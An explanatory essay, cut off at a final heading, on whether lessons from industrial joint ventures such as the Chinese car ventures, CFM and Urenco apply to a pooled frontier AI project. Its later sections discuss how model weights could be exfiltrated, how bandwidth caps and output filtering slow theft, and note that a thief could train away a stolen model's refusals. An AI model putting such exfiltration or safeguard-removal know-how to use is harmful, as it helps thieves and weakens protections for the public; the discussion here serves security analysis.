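# Whether lessons from industrial joint ventures transfer to a pooled frontier AI project

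## What a joint venture is and what a pooled AI project would be

A joint venture is a separate business that two or more parent organisations own and govern together. Companies use joint ventures to share the cost of an oil field or a jet engine, and for decades foreign carmakers accepted them as a condition of building cars in China. Several authors now want rival firms or rival states to do something similar with artificial intelligence. In a pooled project, these rivals would work together to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day.

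Writers propose a pooled AI project for different reasons. Some think that a race between the United States and China could end in war, or in AI systems that nobody controls. Others expect countries outside those two to become dependent on whatever American and Chinese firms choose to sell them. The idea is often called a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory, but CERN's members have an easier task because the results they share have little direct military or commercial value. Each parent company in a joint venture hands over technology that it would rather keep to a partner that may later compete with it. States that are wary of each other would face the same difficulty if they built AI together, so the record of industrial ventures is worth examining. It is less clear that the record applies, because a car factory and an AI laboratory own very different things.

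### How a joint venture works

Suppose one firm has a better process for making batteries, while another has land, permits and customers in a country where the battery maker has none. A licence would let the local firm use the process for a fee. A merger would turn the two into one company. In an equity joint venture, they stay separate and set up a third company, to which each contributes cash, machinery, a site, or the right to use its patents and designs. They agree on what each contribution is worth and take shares accordingly. Know-how is hard to value because it has no market price and its owner can hardly show it to a buyer without giving part of it away.

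Shares entitle the parents to profits and usually to seats on the venture's board. The board appoints the managers, although the parents' agreement may let one parent name the general manager and the other the head of finance. Some senior staff are seconded, which means they remain employees of a parent, work in the venture for a few years and then return. They are valuable largely for their tacit know-how, the unwritten skills that others mostly learn by working with them. They also take what they learn in the venture back to the parent.

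Parents rarely leave every decision to a board majority. They usually require the consent of every parent, or of a large majority of the shares, for certain decisions, such as raising new capital, changing the line of business or winding the company up. A parent with 30 per cent of the shares may therefore be able to block these decisions. This creates a risk of deadlock, in which the owners cannot agree and none can decide alone. The parents also cannot foresee everything when they write the contract, so it matters who holds residual control, the right to decide whatever the contract does not settle.

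A joint venture differs from other companies with two large shareholders because its parents also run businesses of their own. A parent gains when the venture does well, and also when it takes something useful from the venture back to its own factories. Anything it takes beyond what its partner agreed to share is leakage. A parent may send its engineers partly to teach and partly to learn, and its partner has to guess how much of each it intends.

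### Technology for a market: the Chinese car ventures

Governments and firms used that double interest most openly in the Chinese car industry. According to *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024), Chinese policymakers got the idea of a joint venture from a General Motors delegation in 1978, when the whole country made about 2,600 passenger vehicles a year. The foreign maker would bring know-how and product lines, and the Chinese partner would bring factories and labour. American Motors set up the first such venture in Beijing in 1983, and Volkswagen followed in Shanghai a year later.

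For China the early results were poor. The ventures mostly assembled imported "knockdown kits", which contained every part of a car. Before 1994 China charged a tariff of 180 to 220 per cent on finished passenger vehicles and less on parts, so a foreign maker could ship an outdated model in pieces and still earn well on it. Competition was weak and no rule required technology transfer, so little took place.

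In 1994 the State Council, China's central government, adopted an industrial policy that formalised the exchange of foreign technology for market access, which economists call quid pro quo. A foreign company that wanted to make cars in China had to do so through a joint venture in which it owned at most 50 per cent. The venture had to run its own research centre, could no longer assemble kits, and had incentives to buy Chinese parts. The Chinese parent was always a state-owned enterprise, which gave the government oversight of the venture's main decisions.

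Bai and colleagues think the 50 per cent figure probably reflects a compromise among three parties. The government wanted a car industry that could compete abroad, the state-owned carmakers cared more about short-term production and sales targets, and the foreign firms wanted a foothold in a growing market without creating a competitor. Holding half the shares gave the Chinese side a firm say over product development and the choice of suppliers, where much of the learning takes place. A lower foreign share would have worsened what economists call the hold-up problem, in which a partner reopens the terms after a firm has sunk money into a plant and brought in its designs. A minority owner has little power to resist. Foreign firms' actual shares fit this account fairly well. In the first four ventures, all older than the policy, they held 31, 50, 40 and 30 per cent; after 1994 they almost always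 held exactly 50. Part of the rise may reflect growing confidence that China would not expropriate them. Bai and colleagues leave open whether 50 per cent was the best choice.

The Chinese parent companies gained modest but measurable know-how. Foreign firms often regarded the policy as coercion, and the first Trump administration cited it as a main reason for its tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods in 2018. China lifted the cap on foreign ownership of carmakers in 2022.

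### What a frontier AI developer owns

A carmaker's technology is spread across its designs, tools, suppliers and the habits of its workforce. A frontier AI developer's position depends on fewer things, and giving a partner access to them has different effects.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Together with the code to run them, they make up the working model. They are stored in a file, so a holder with enough chips can run the model without further help from its developers. The holder can also fine-tune it, which means training it briefly again to adjust its behaviour to a purpose or a set of rules. Developers often fine-tune one general "base model" into several products.

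Research know-how is the ability to make the next model. It includes knowing how to choose training data, how to design the network, in what order to train it for different skills, and which experiments have failed. Some of this knowledge is in code and documents, and some is tacit. Someone who obtains only the weights has today's model, whereas someone who acquires the know-how may be able to build its successor. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers mostly protect this knowledge as trade secrets and avoid patents, which would require them to publish it. The paper also suggests that money does not easily replace know-how, since Meta had abundant chips and data in 2025 and still appeared to struggle, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. That is an interpretation of one company's troubles,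 though it fits the salaries that developers pay.

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run models. Training requires a large concentration of chips, and its cost does not depend on how many people later use the model. Running the finished model, called inference, costs more with each additional user. If ten countries train one model together instead of one each, they pay the fixed cost of training once rather than ten times. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading cluster of chips more than $20 billion. They warn that the method behind these figures is unreliable, and they list other forecasts that are several times higher.

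### Four proposals and China's place in them

Of the four proposals that spell out terms in some detail, only *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) makes China a founding partner. Goldstein and Salib argue that if each side believes the winner of an AI race will dominate the loser, the side that falls behind has a reason to attack before it is too late. They think disarmament will not work because the same models that have military uses will also cure diseases and create wealth, which neither country will give up. Each could promise to share its best model with the other, since a copy costs almost nothing, but each would suspect the other of sharing an inferior version. They therefore propose a single joint laboratory that is better than any other in the world. As long as it stays ahead, a country with access to its products knows that it is at the frontier.

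The laboratory would merge the talent, knowledge and intellectual property of two leading developers, and Goldstein and Salib suggest OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would channel their AI investment into it. It would train one base model and fine-tune it into an American and a Chinese version, and the two countries would split the compute for inference about equally. Goldstein and Salib call this a merger, but it is structurally a joint venture, because the states behind the laboratory would remain rivals with their own armies and industries. They do not specify a division of shares, a board, a site for the data centres or a procedure for parting. More seriously, the whole scheme depends on neither government keeping a stronger project in secret, and they do not explain how either government would check.

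*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) considers the same combination and calls it "neither feasible nor desirable". Belfield thinks frontier AI has too much military value and the risk of espionage and stolen models is too high. He instead proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies, with the programme that developed the F-35 fighter as the closest precedent. Allies paid into that US-led project, and their tier of contribution determined how much technology they received and how early. Belfield expects a similar hierarchy in AI. The allies would state their conditions before joining, could object later and could always leave, but he doubts that the US government would give them a vote. This makes his partnership look less like a joint venture than a contract with a dominant customer. Agreements with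 adversaries come only at the end of his five stages, and they concern monitoring and verification.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) takes a position between these two. In it, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.) The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. China would not be a founder, because the plan assumes the United States would refuse, but it would be invited to join and buy shares. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group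 to make China more likely to accept.

On paper, this proposal is the closest of the four to an industrial joint venture. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them; 10 per cent would go to well-behaved countries in general, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would follow equity, with a higher bar for a list of major decisions. The organisation would own the models and hire one or more existing companies to develop them. But members would have to stop training frontier models outside the project unless it approved, which goes well beyond ordinary business practice. A car company that joined a venture in China, for example, could still make cars everywhere else. MacAskill describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

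Abecassis and colleagues, a group centred on Oxford, propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with real strength in AI research, data or chips but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone. The United States and China would not be members. The partners would pool these resources and share the results according to what each had contributed. Matching American computing power would be hard. By the count Abecassis and colleagues use, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, and the rest of the G7 had 79,000. The European Union plans five large sites with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but these would depend on continued access to hardware sold largely by American companies. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from, or work in, countries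 other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left those countries for American employers, so some of the 87 are researchers the partnership might try to recruit, not ones its members already have.

The following table sets the main terms side by side.

| Proposal | Place of China | Who decides | Where the compute stands | What members receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib | Equal partner | Not specified | Not specified | Their own fine-tuned version and about half of the inference compute |
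| Forethought | Invited, not a founder | Members, by equity | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Profits in proportion to investment, influence, and the right to buy frontier chips |
| Belfield | Excluded | Mainly the United States | In the United States | Access through a central service, or copies for licensed bodies in each country |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Excluded, as is the United States | Appointed leaders under member oversight | A few core sites among the members | Licences to the models, possibly scaled to contributions |

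Official talks between Washington and Beijing are a long way from any joint development. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to open a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents, but the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect them to discuss technological cooperation. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could give no details of them.

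### What each parent brings

In the car ventures, each parent contributed something the other needed. Volkswagen could design a modern car, which Shanghai's tractor company could not do, and the Chinese government could open the Chinese market to Volkswagen. The government was able to set the terms for everyone because only it could grant permission to build cars in China.

A US–China laboratory would have no such asymmetry. Both sides would bring researchers and methods, and neither needs the other's permission to build AI at home. Goldstein and Salib treat this as an advantage, since each researcher's ideas add to a common stock. But it also means that the two sides would no longer be exchanging technology for a market. Each government would mainly get assurance that the other is not pulling ahead, and in return would give up its own attempt to do so. Whether the other government is keeping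 that promise is harder to check than whether China had kept its side of a car venture, which a foreign carmaker could see from its sales.

The two sides also have very unequal amounts of compute. In the same October 2025 count, China had the equivalent of 231,000 H100 chips, and the two countries together had about 1,310,000. Splitting that stock equally would require the United States to hand over some 424,000, about two-fifths of its own. This calculation is crude because part of the stock would go to training and the chips need not physically move; China could instead receive most of the new ones for a time. Either way, the United States would give up a large amount of compute. American policy currently runs in the opposite direction. KJZZ reported that Trump said in November 2026 that he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none.

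The bargain in Belfield's partnership is closer to the one in the car industry. The United States has the leading developers, and its allies have things those developers need: Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, cheap Canadian and Scandinavian electricity, and money. In return, the allies would get access to the technology. The bridge powers would mostly contribute the same kinds of resources as one another, and would join forces because no member's share is large enough alone. General claims about what joint ventures teach about pooled AI therefore need care, because both categories include more than one kind of bargain.

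### When a lesson transfers

A lesson from joint ventures transfers to a pooled AI project only if the cause behind it is also present there. Similarities such as wary partners, a shared laboratory and government involvement are not enough. Applying a lesson therefore requires knowing why something happened in the joint ventures and checking whether the same mechanism would operate in the AI project, where it may be stronger, weaker or have the opposite effect.

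The knockdown kits suggest that a partner with better technology will send its old technology and keep the new at home. Foreign carmakers did this for profit, since a high tariff and weak competition let them earn money from outdated models. That motive would not carry over to a US–China laboratory, which would have no captive customers. An outdated base model would also be useless to both parents, because it would no longer assure either of them that it was at the frontier. But a parent could still hold technology back. The first ventures had no rule on what the foreign parent must hand over, and Goldstein and Salib's laboratory, as they describe it, has no means of checking what either government withholds. A government with a military reason to keep its best work at home could use that gap. The history of the kits doesn't show how likely this is, but it gives the founders a reason to settle,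 before they pool anything, what each must contribute and how the other can verify it.

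## How know-how leaks from joint-venture factories

A foreign carmaker that decides to build a current model in China has to teach the joint venture how. When Volkswagen formed a second Chinese venture in 1991 with First Auto Works (FAW), it handed over its own designs for the cars (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018, *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers*). The foreign parent also sends engineers, trains suppliers and shows workers how to test what they make. The contract provides for all of this, so it does not count as leakage.

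Much of the foreign parent's skill reaches the joint venture. Bai and colleagues compared cars from Chinese joint ventures with cars that the same foreign makers sold in the United States between 2008 and 2012. The two groups had similar strengths and weaknesses, and the similarity was clearest between cars that shared a model name.

Leakage begins when knowledge passes from the venture to its Chinese parent, which also makes cars under its own brands. An engineer who has spent five years tuning engines in the venture may take a job in the parent's design office. A supplier that has learned to cast a gearbox housing to German tolerances can offer the same housing to the parent, and later to carmakers that have no foreign partner. Jiang and colleagues list other channels, including joint patents, social gatherings and outright theft. They point out that a government could not bring a World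 Trade Organization (WTO) case over engineers talking in a restaurant. Strict patent law and a careful contract would therefore stop only part of the leakage.

### Why learning takes years

How much a firm gains from leaked know-how depends on its absorptive capacity, which is its ability to understand and use what reaches it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who made the term common around 1990, argued that firms build this ability largely by doing their own research. An engineer who has never designed a gearbox can measure every part of a rival's and still not know which dimensions matter, or which shapes the rival tried and gave up. An engineer who has designed several, even bad ones, will learn far more from the same measurements.

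The Chinese carmakers began with almost none of this ability in passenger cars. *Learning through the international joint venture* (Nam, 2014) links the ventures' partial success in building local capability to the large skill gap between the partners. The Chinese parent companies also had little chance to practise, since few of them sold passenger cars of their own before 2000. SAIC, Volkswagen's partner in Shanghai, launched its own brand in 2006, more than twenty years after the venture began, and Dongfeng introduced its first model in 2009.

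A company may need more than technical skill to adopt a partner's methods. General Motors had plenty of capable engineers when it opened a joint plant with Toyota in California in 1984, and Toyota taught its production methods there openly. GM still took many years to get those methods working in its other factories. The methods depended on how a whole plant dealt with its workers and suppliers, so the managers who returned from California could not install them alone, even though they could describe them.

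### What the Chinese parents learned

J.D. Power, a market-research company, used two surveys to question buyers of nearly every car model built in China from 2001 to 2014. One had more than 200 questions about faults in the first 90 days, and in the other, owners rated over 100 features. The answers fall into nineteen categories, such as the engine, the seats and fuel economy. Between 2001 and 2003, owners reported 485 faults per 100 cars in the Chinese parents' own models and 276 in the ventures' models. By 2014, the figures had fallen to 123 and 95.

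That improvement alone is weak evidence of leakage, because Chinese firms without a foreign partner also improved, from 348 faults to 133. Comparing the Chinese parents before and after they formed ventures is impossible, because they made no passenger cars before. The parents were also all state-owned, while many firms without partners were private.

Bai and colleagues avoid these problems by comparing each car's strengths and weaknesses with its own overall quality. BMW's venture with the Chinese firm Brilliance makes cars with better engines than those from Toyota's venture with FAW, but with worse interiors. If Brilliance's own cars also have unusually good engines for their overall quality, and FAW's own cars have unusually good interiors, each Chinese parent has probably learned from its venture. A larger research budget or better management would tend to improve all parts of a car,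 so neither would readily produce this pattern.

To measure a model's relative strength on one dimension of quality in a given year, Bai and colleagues take its quality on that dimension and subtract its overall quality, then whatever cars of the same class have in common on that dimension that year. They then pair every Chinese model with every venture model on sale in the same year and test whether the two models in a pair are more alike when they have an ownership link. Of the 13,946 distinct pairs, 723 have such a link.

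A Chinese parent's own models resemble its joint venture's models modestly more than other Chinese firms' models do. When a venture's model scores one standard deviation higher on some dimension, the parent's own models in the same class score 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese firms' models do. The corresponding figure for two models from the same venture is 0.584, so the Chinese parents reproduced about a sixth of the likeness that exists within a single venture.

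To estimate how much this contributed to overall quality, Bai and colleagues apply the same 0.098 to the whole gap between the two groups. The Chinese parents' models had 498 faults per 100 cars in 2001, and the ventures' models averaged 179 over the period. The gap is 319 faults, and 0.098 of that is about 31. Faults in the Chinese parents' models fell by 375 per 100 cars in all, so the ownership link accounts for 8.3 per cent of the improvement. They report the same share in the version published in the *American Economic Review* in November 2025. The figure depends on the assumption, which the data cannot confirm, that a firm closes a general quality gap at the same rate as it picks up its partner's particular strengths.

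The basic result survives most of the obvious objections. Partners might have chosen each other because they were already alike, but the similarity is concentrated in ventures from before 2000, when the Chinese partners had hardly any cars to compare. The similarity also persists when the two firms' plants are in different provinces. Purchases of technology cannot explain it, since only 27 of 10,626 recorded patent transfers and licences in the car industry came from a joint venture. However, the number of firms is small. When Bai and colleagues randomly reassigned whole firms to partners, about 8 per cent of the draws produced an effect as large as the real one, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out.

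Signs of learning appeared only in ventures more than ten years old, where the estimate was 0.131. Ventures less than five years old showed none, and the estimate for those between five and ten years old was 0.001, effectively zero. Older ventures might differ from younger ones in other ways, since many of them began in the 1980s and 1990s, when the industry was very different. But the likeness also grew over time within the same partnership, as it would if learning were gradual.

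Bai and colleagues studied how this knowledge spread by tracing the careers of 52,898 LinkedIn users who had worked in the industry. Of those who left a venture for a Chinese carmaker, 27.2 per cent went to the venture's own Chinese parent, compared with the 9.3 per cent expected if they had moved at random. These extra moves account for about 34 per cent of the leakage. Shared suppliers account for another 14 per cent. Linked pairs of models had 12 suppliers in common on average, compared with 5.4 for unlinked pairs. Both estimates rest on correlations in incomplete data, since many workers never join LinkedIn, and they leave about half of the leakage unexplained. Some of the rest may have come from direct observation. Leakage increased with the number of cars the venture had built, but not with the number the Chinese parent had built itself, so watching the venture seems to have mattered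 more than practice on the parent's own line.

All these figures compare Chinese parents with other Chinese firms, so they measure only the extra benefit of being a parent. If Volkswagen trained a brake supplier and every Chinese carmaker then bought better brakes, the method would record no leakage. It would also miss anything that made cars cheaper to build without making them better. The total leakage from foreign carmakers to Chinese ones could therefore be much larger than 8.3 per cent of the improvement. The total matters more than the partner's share to a foreign parent worried about future competitors in general.

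### Leakage across Chinese manufacturing

Jiang and colleagues cover far more ventures in less detail. They match China's official list of international joint ventures from 1998 to 2007 with company accounts and patent records. *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer*, an earlier version of their paper, counts these as roughly a quarter of international joint ventures worldwide.

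Foreign investors preferred to partner with large, productive firms that exported and held patents, and with firms that received government subsidies. These firms might have done well without a foreign partner, so simply comparing them with other firms would exaggerate what they learned. Jiang and colleagues therefore use difference-in-differences. They measure how much a firm changed after it became a partner, then subtract how much firms that never had a foreign partner changed over the same years. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which nobody can observe directly. But the groups did not diverge in the seven years before a venture began.

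After a venture began, the Chinese partner's productivity rose by an average of 7.3 per cent, or by 15 per cent under a method that allows the effect to vary between firms. Patent applications rose by about 5 per cent, but the absolute increase was tiny because the average partner filed less than one application every two years. The productivity measure uses revenue, not physical output, so it may include some gains that have little to do with know-how, such as better prices for the same goods. The effect was larger when the foreign investor came from the United States or Britain, which suggests that the quality of the foreign technology mattered.

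These gains also came sooner than those in the car industry. Many of the ventures made clothes, textiles or electronics, and a partner that already ran a competent factory had less to learn before it could use a better process. The ten-year delay in cars reflects both how far behind the Chinese carmakers were and how ventures work.

Jiang and colleagues also estimate spillovers to Chinese firms that had no part in any venture, which the car study leaves out, by comparing industries where joint ventures made larger and smaller shares of sales. Each additional percentage point of that share was associated with about 0.9 per cent higher productivity among these firms up to 2001, and about 1.5 per cent afterwards. They roughly calculate that spillovers within industries account for about 5 per cent of the rise in average productivity between 1998 and 2007. Firms that sold parts to ventures also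 became more productive after 2001, but there is no sign that firms buying from ventures did. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on partners, because foreign investors may have picked industries that were about to grow.

Leakage increased after 2001, even though China joined the WTO that December and made changes that might be expected to reduce it. China promised better protection for intellectual property and let foreign firms in many industries operate without a local partner. Jiang and colleagues think that foreign firms trusted the new rules and so brought better technology, and that Chinese firms were by then better able to learn from it. This account also fits the kit-assembly ventures of the 1980s, which leaked little mainly because the foreign makers had brought so little. Low leakage may therefore mean only that the partners are sharing nothing valuable.

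### Partners that prefer not to upgrade

In Jiang and colleagues' data, state ownership reduced what a partner gained. Their estimates imply that a wholly state-owned partner would have gained nothing, though the estimates are imprecise on this point. All the Chinese parents in the car industry were state-owned, so weak incentives to use foreign technology may have been more of a problem for them than lack of access to it.

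*Joint ventures and technology adoption* (Howell, 2018) found that when China introduced fuel economy standards, Chinese carmakers with joint ventures lowered the quality and price of their own cars compared with carmakers that had no ventures. A carmaker could meet the standards with better technology or by making its cars worse in other respects, such as smaller or less powerful. If the ventures had made technology cheaper to acquire, the carmakers that had them should have found it easier to upgrade.

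Howell attributes this to cannibalisation. Suppose a Chinese parent would earn $1,000 on each improved car sold under its own brand. If the buyer would otherwise have bought the venture's car, on which the parent's share of the profit is $800, the sale adds only $200 to the parent's profit. A rival without a venture would gain the full $1,000. The parent may therefore decide not to build the better car even if it knows how.

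Howell's result is compatible with that of Bai and colleagues, who control for each car's overall quality before they look for leakage. They would therefore detect a firm that copied its partner's engines even if it spent too little on its cars as a whole. Their household survey evidence is a more serious difficulty for Howell, because most buyers did not treat the ventures' cars, which were much more expensive, as close substitutes for the Chinese parents' cars. The risk of cannibalisation could still have held the parents back, since a large improvement would have brought their cars into competition with the ventures'. On either view, the amount of leakage depends on what the recipient wants as well as on what it can learn.

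### When the firm gains and its country loses

A foreign parent company knows that it may be training a competitor, and it can weigh that risk against its profits in China. Other firms in its home country may face the same new competitor without sharing those profits. *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer* (Choi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) builds an economic model around this difference.

In the model, each industry in each country has a leading firm and a smaller "fringe" firm. The American leader can form a venture with the Chinese leader, which gives it cheaper labour and lets it sell in China without trade costs. But the venture also raises the chance each year that the American leader's technology will pass to its partner. The Chinese fringe firm then benefits indirectly. The American leader bargains with its partner over the gains, so it receives some payment for the technology that leaks.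 The American fringe firm receives nothing and loses sales as both Chinese firms improve.

Choi and colleagues fit the model to data on Chinese and American companies, then use it to estimate what would have happened if the United States had banned the ventures from 1999. American welfare would have been 1.2 per cent higher, equivalent to a permanent 1.2 per cent rise in household consumption. The leaders' profits would have been 22 per cent lower, while the fringe firms' profits would have been 4.9 per cent higher and real wages 2.9 per cent higher. Chinese welfare would have been 10.3 per cent lower. In the model, Chinese leaders do less research when they can rely on leakage from the ventures, and in the longer run American leaders also do less, because any advantage they gain doesn't last as long.

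The 1.2 per cent is a small net difference between large effects in opposite directions. It depends on the fringe firms making sales of their own. In many models of this type they only limit what the leader can charge, and Choi and colleagues say it is unclear whether there would be too many ventures in such a model. The result also depends on the technology gap between the two countries. A ban beginning in 2025, when the gap was much smaller, would make Americans worse off, because they would lose the immediate gains from ventures while protecting little. The working paper has not yet gone through peer review.

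In one variation of the model, leading American firms must compensate the fringe firms for their losses. They then form far fewer ventures, and banning those that remain would reduce American welfare. This shows that the harm arises because the firm deciding what to share does not bear all of the loss, so leakage alone does not make a venture bad for the country.

### A sealed engine and a stolen centrifuge

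Some parent companies protect their know-how by dividing the work. The American company General Electric and the French engine maker Snecma founded CFM International as equal partners in 1974 to build an airliner engine. GE mainly contributed the core, the hot, high-pressure section where the engine compresses air and burns fuel. GE had developed this core for the B-1 bomber's engine, and in 1972 the US government refused to let it send the technology to France. Presidents Nixon and Pompidou agreed in 1973 that GE would build the cores in the United States and ship them sealed, while Snecma would make the fan and the low-pressure sections around them.

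Snecma had to know the core's dimensions and how air, heat and force passed in and out of it, but not how GE had achieved the core's performance. The resulting engine, the CFM56, became one of the best-selling jet engines ever made, so withholding the core's design didn't ruin the venture. It is less clear how much the secrecy protected GE. Snecma had designed fighter engines for decades and later developed a modern core for the Rafale fighter. The arrangement may have kept GE's design from Snecma, but it did not stop Snecma from learning to build cores by other means. It was also possible only because two companies can make parts of an engine separately and then bolt them together.

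The Urenco programme could not contain its know-how in this way. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together in gas centrifuges, tubes that spin fast enough to separate the lighter form of uranium, which reactors and bombs need, from the heavier one. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for an Amsterdam engineering company that was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the Dutch enrichment site helping to translate German design documents. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which companies supplied the parts.

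Khan had advantages that few recipients of leaked technology have: drawings, first-hand experience, government money, his own laboratory, and European companies willing to sell him components. Pakistan still did not enrich even a small amount of uranium until 1978, or produce weapons-grade material in quantity until the early 1980s. Its engineers had to learn to make rotors that would not shatter at very high speed and to keep large numbers of machines running together. Starting in 1997, Libya bought complete centrifuges of the same basic design, along with parts for many more, from Khan's network. Libya was much less able to use them, and it still had no working plant when it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003.

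The delay of a few years was little comfort to Urenco's owners, since they had excluded Pakistan entirely and the result was only postponed. The case also shows that a venture's greatest security risk may not be its partners. When the three governments pooled their work, its secrecy came to depend on the security practices of every contractor that any of them employed.

### The lesson to test on AI

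Some know-how leaked from joint-venture factories, usually slowly, and much of it passed through people and suppliers. The leakage was slow because a recipient had to reproduce what it had learned with its own staff, machines and suppliers before it could make anything. That delay will not protect any part of an AI project's technology that works as soon as someone obtains it. Where the knowledge is mainly tacit, staff moves between employers should matter at least as much as they did in the car industry. A recipient's absorptive capacity will also matter, and rival AI developers have far more of it to begin with than the Chinese carmakers had in 1984. The CFM example applies only if the partners can do useful work around a part they are not allowed to open.

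## Copying model weights

Anyone with the software and enough chips can use model weights the day they arrive, so the delay that slowed leakage from the car ventures disappears. Absorptive capacity matters much less, because the recipient only has to run the model and doesn't need to know how it was made.

A carmaker that saw its methods turning up in its partner's own cars could still slow the next transfer or call its engineers home before most of the possible loss had occurred. An AI developer that discovers a completed theft of its weights has lost the whole model at once, and it can't recall the file or find out how many copies the thief has made. A pooled project therefore has to prevent weights from leaking.

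### How long the copying takes

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, would take up 1.05 terabytes if the developer stored each parameter in one byte. That is small enough for a portable drive. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second would transfer the file's 8.4 trillion bits in 14 minutes. At 1 megabit a second, slower than most home broadband, the transfer would take about 97 days.

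A developer can therefore restore some of the delay that factories had by nature, by keeping the weights on a closed network and capping the rate at which data leaves. A thief who has taken over a machine inside the network must then keep up an abnormal transfer for three months. If the developer notices on day 20, the thief has about a fifth of the file, which is probably useless without the rest. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a limit of this kind in May 2025 and noted that the size of the weights now helps the defender.

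The 97-day estimate depends on the size of the file. Developers can often store each parameter in half a byte with little loss of quality, and a thief who managed to compress the file that way would need only 49 days. A larger model would take longer to copy. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has nearly three trillion parameters and would take about nine months at one byte per parameter.

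The cap is also harder to keep low once the model has many users. Models produce text in tokens, which are fragments of words that take up about four bytes each, so 1 megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens a second. A service that sends out a million tokens a second needs 32 megabits a second, and a thief who could take over that whole channel would have the file in three days. The developer can make this difficult by passing all answers through a separate machine that lets only ordinary text through. A network limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying the file out on a drive, so the building needs protection too.

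All of this would be harder for a pooled project than for a single company. Forethought's plan spreads the data centres over several countries, and each new version of the model would have to reach them. At the capped rate, each transfer would take months, so the members would have to open fast links between sites or send drives under guard. Either would give a thief a quicker way to steal the weights.

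### What a thief still needs

Running the model takes compute. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just loading the weights in the example would take 14 chips. That is about two standard AI servers, which a criminal group could rent. Serving a whole country would take far more. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued that models like Kimi K3 are not truly free because running them at scale still requires expensive hardware, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that argument, but Goldstein and Salib accept it too. They observe that a state with 10,000 times less compute than its rival can run 10,000 times fewer copies, so they want to split inference compute equally.

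How much the shortage matters depends on what the copies are for. A few dozen may be enough to search a rival's software for weaknesses, while doing a large share of a country's office work would take an enormous number.

The file also lacks the research know-how needed to build the next model. Someone who has the file can still train away the model's refusals to help with weapons or hacking, and use the model as a research assistant. But a thief without that know-how and a lot of compute would probably fall behind when the owner releases a successor.

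### How long a stolen model keeps its lead

One way to estimate how long a stolen model stays valuable is to look at open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once an open model is as good as the stolen one, the thief has nothing that others can't get for free. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. In October 2025, it had found a lag of about three months.

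On that estimate, a thief who copied a model on the day of its release would have a better model than the free alternatives for about four months. If a cap on bandwidth stretched the copying to 97 days, only three and a half weeks of that lead would remain. Slowing the theft therefore reduces its value even if nobody notices the copying.

Four months may be too short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that the lag in cyber capabilities is six to seven months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured four to seven months in its tests of hacking skills and had earlier found six to ten. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that correction to the average lag would give nearly eight months.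 A thief who copied the weights before the release would also gain the time during which only the developer has the model.

These estimates all describe a market with many competing companies, and a pooled project might change that. Open models stay close to the frontier because rival companies keep training and releasing them. Members of Forethought's project would agree to stop frontier training outside it, and Goldstein and Salib's laboratory might absorb DeepSeek, which has been one of the main sources of open models. If progress outside the pool slowed, a model stolen from the pool would stay ahead for longer. A successful pool would therefore have to guard a model more valuable than any company's is now.

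A model that others have overtaken can still be useful. Most corporate work doesn't require the smartest model, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, though the ranking exaggerates the Chinese share because most customers of the American companies don't buy through it. Attackers don't always need the best model either. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open model, GLM 5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. The shelf life thus measures how long the thief has an advantage over everyone else, but a copy may do harm for longer.

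### Learning from a model's answers

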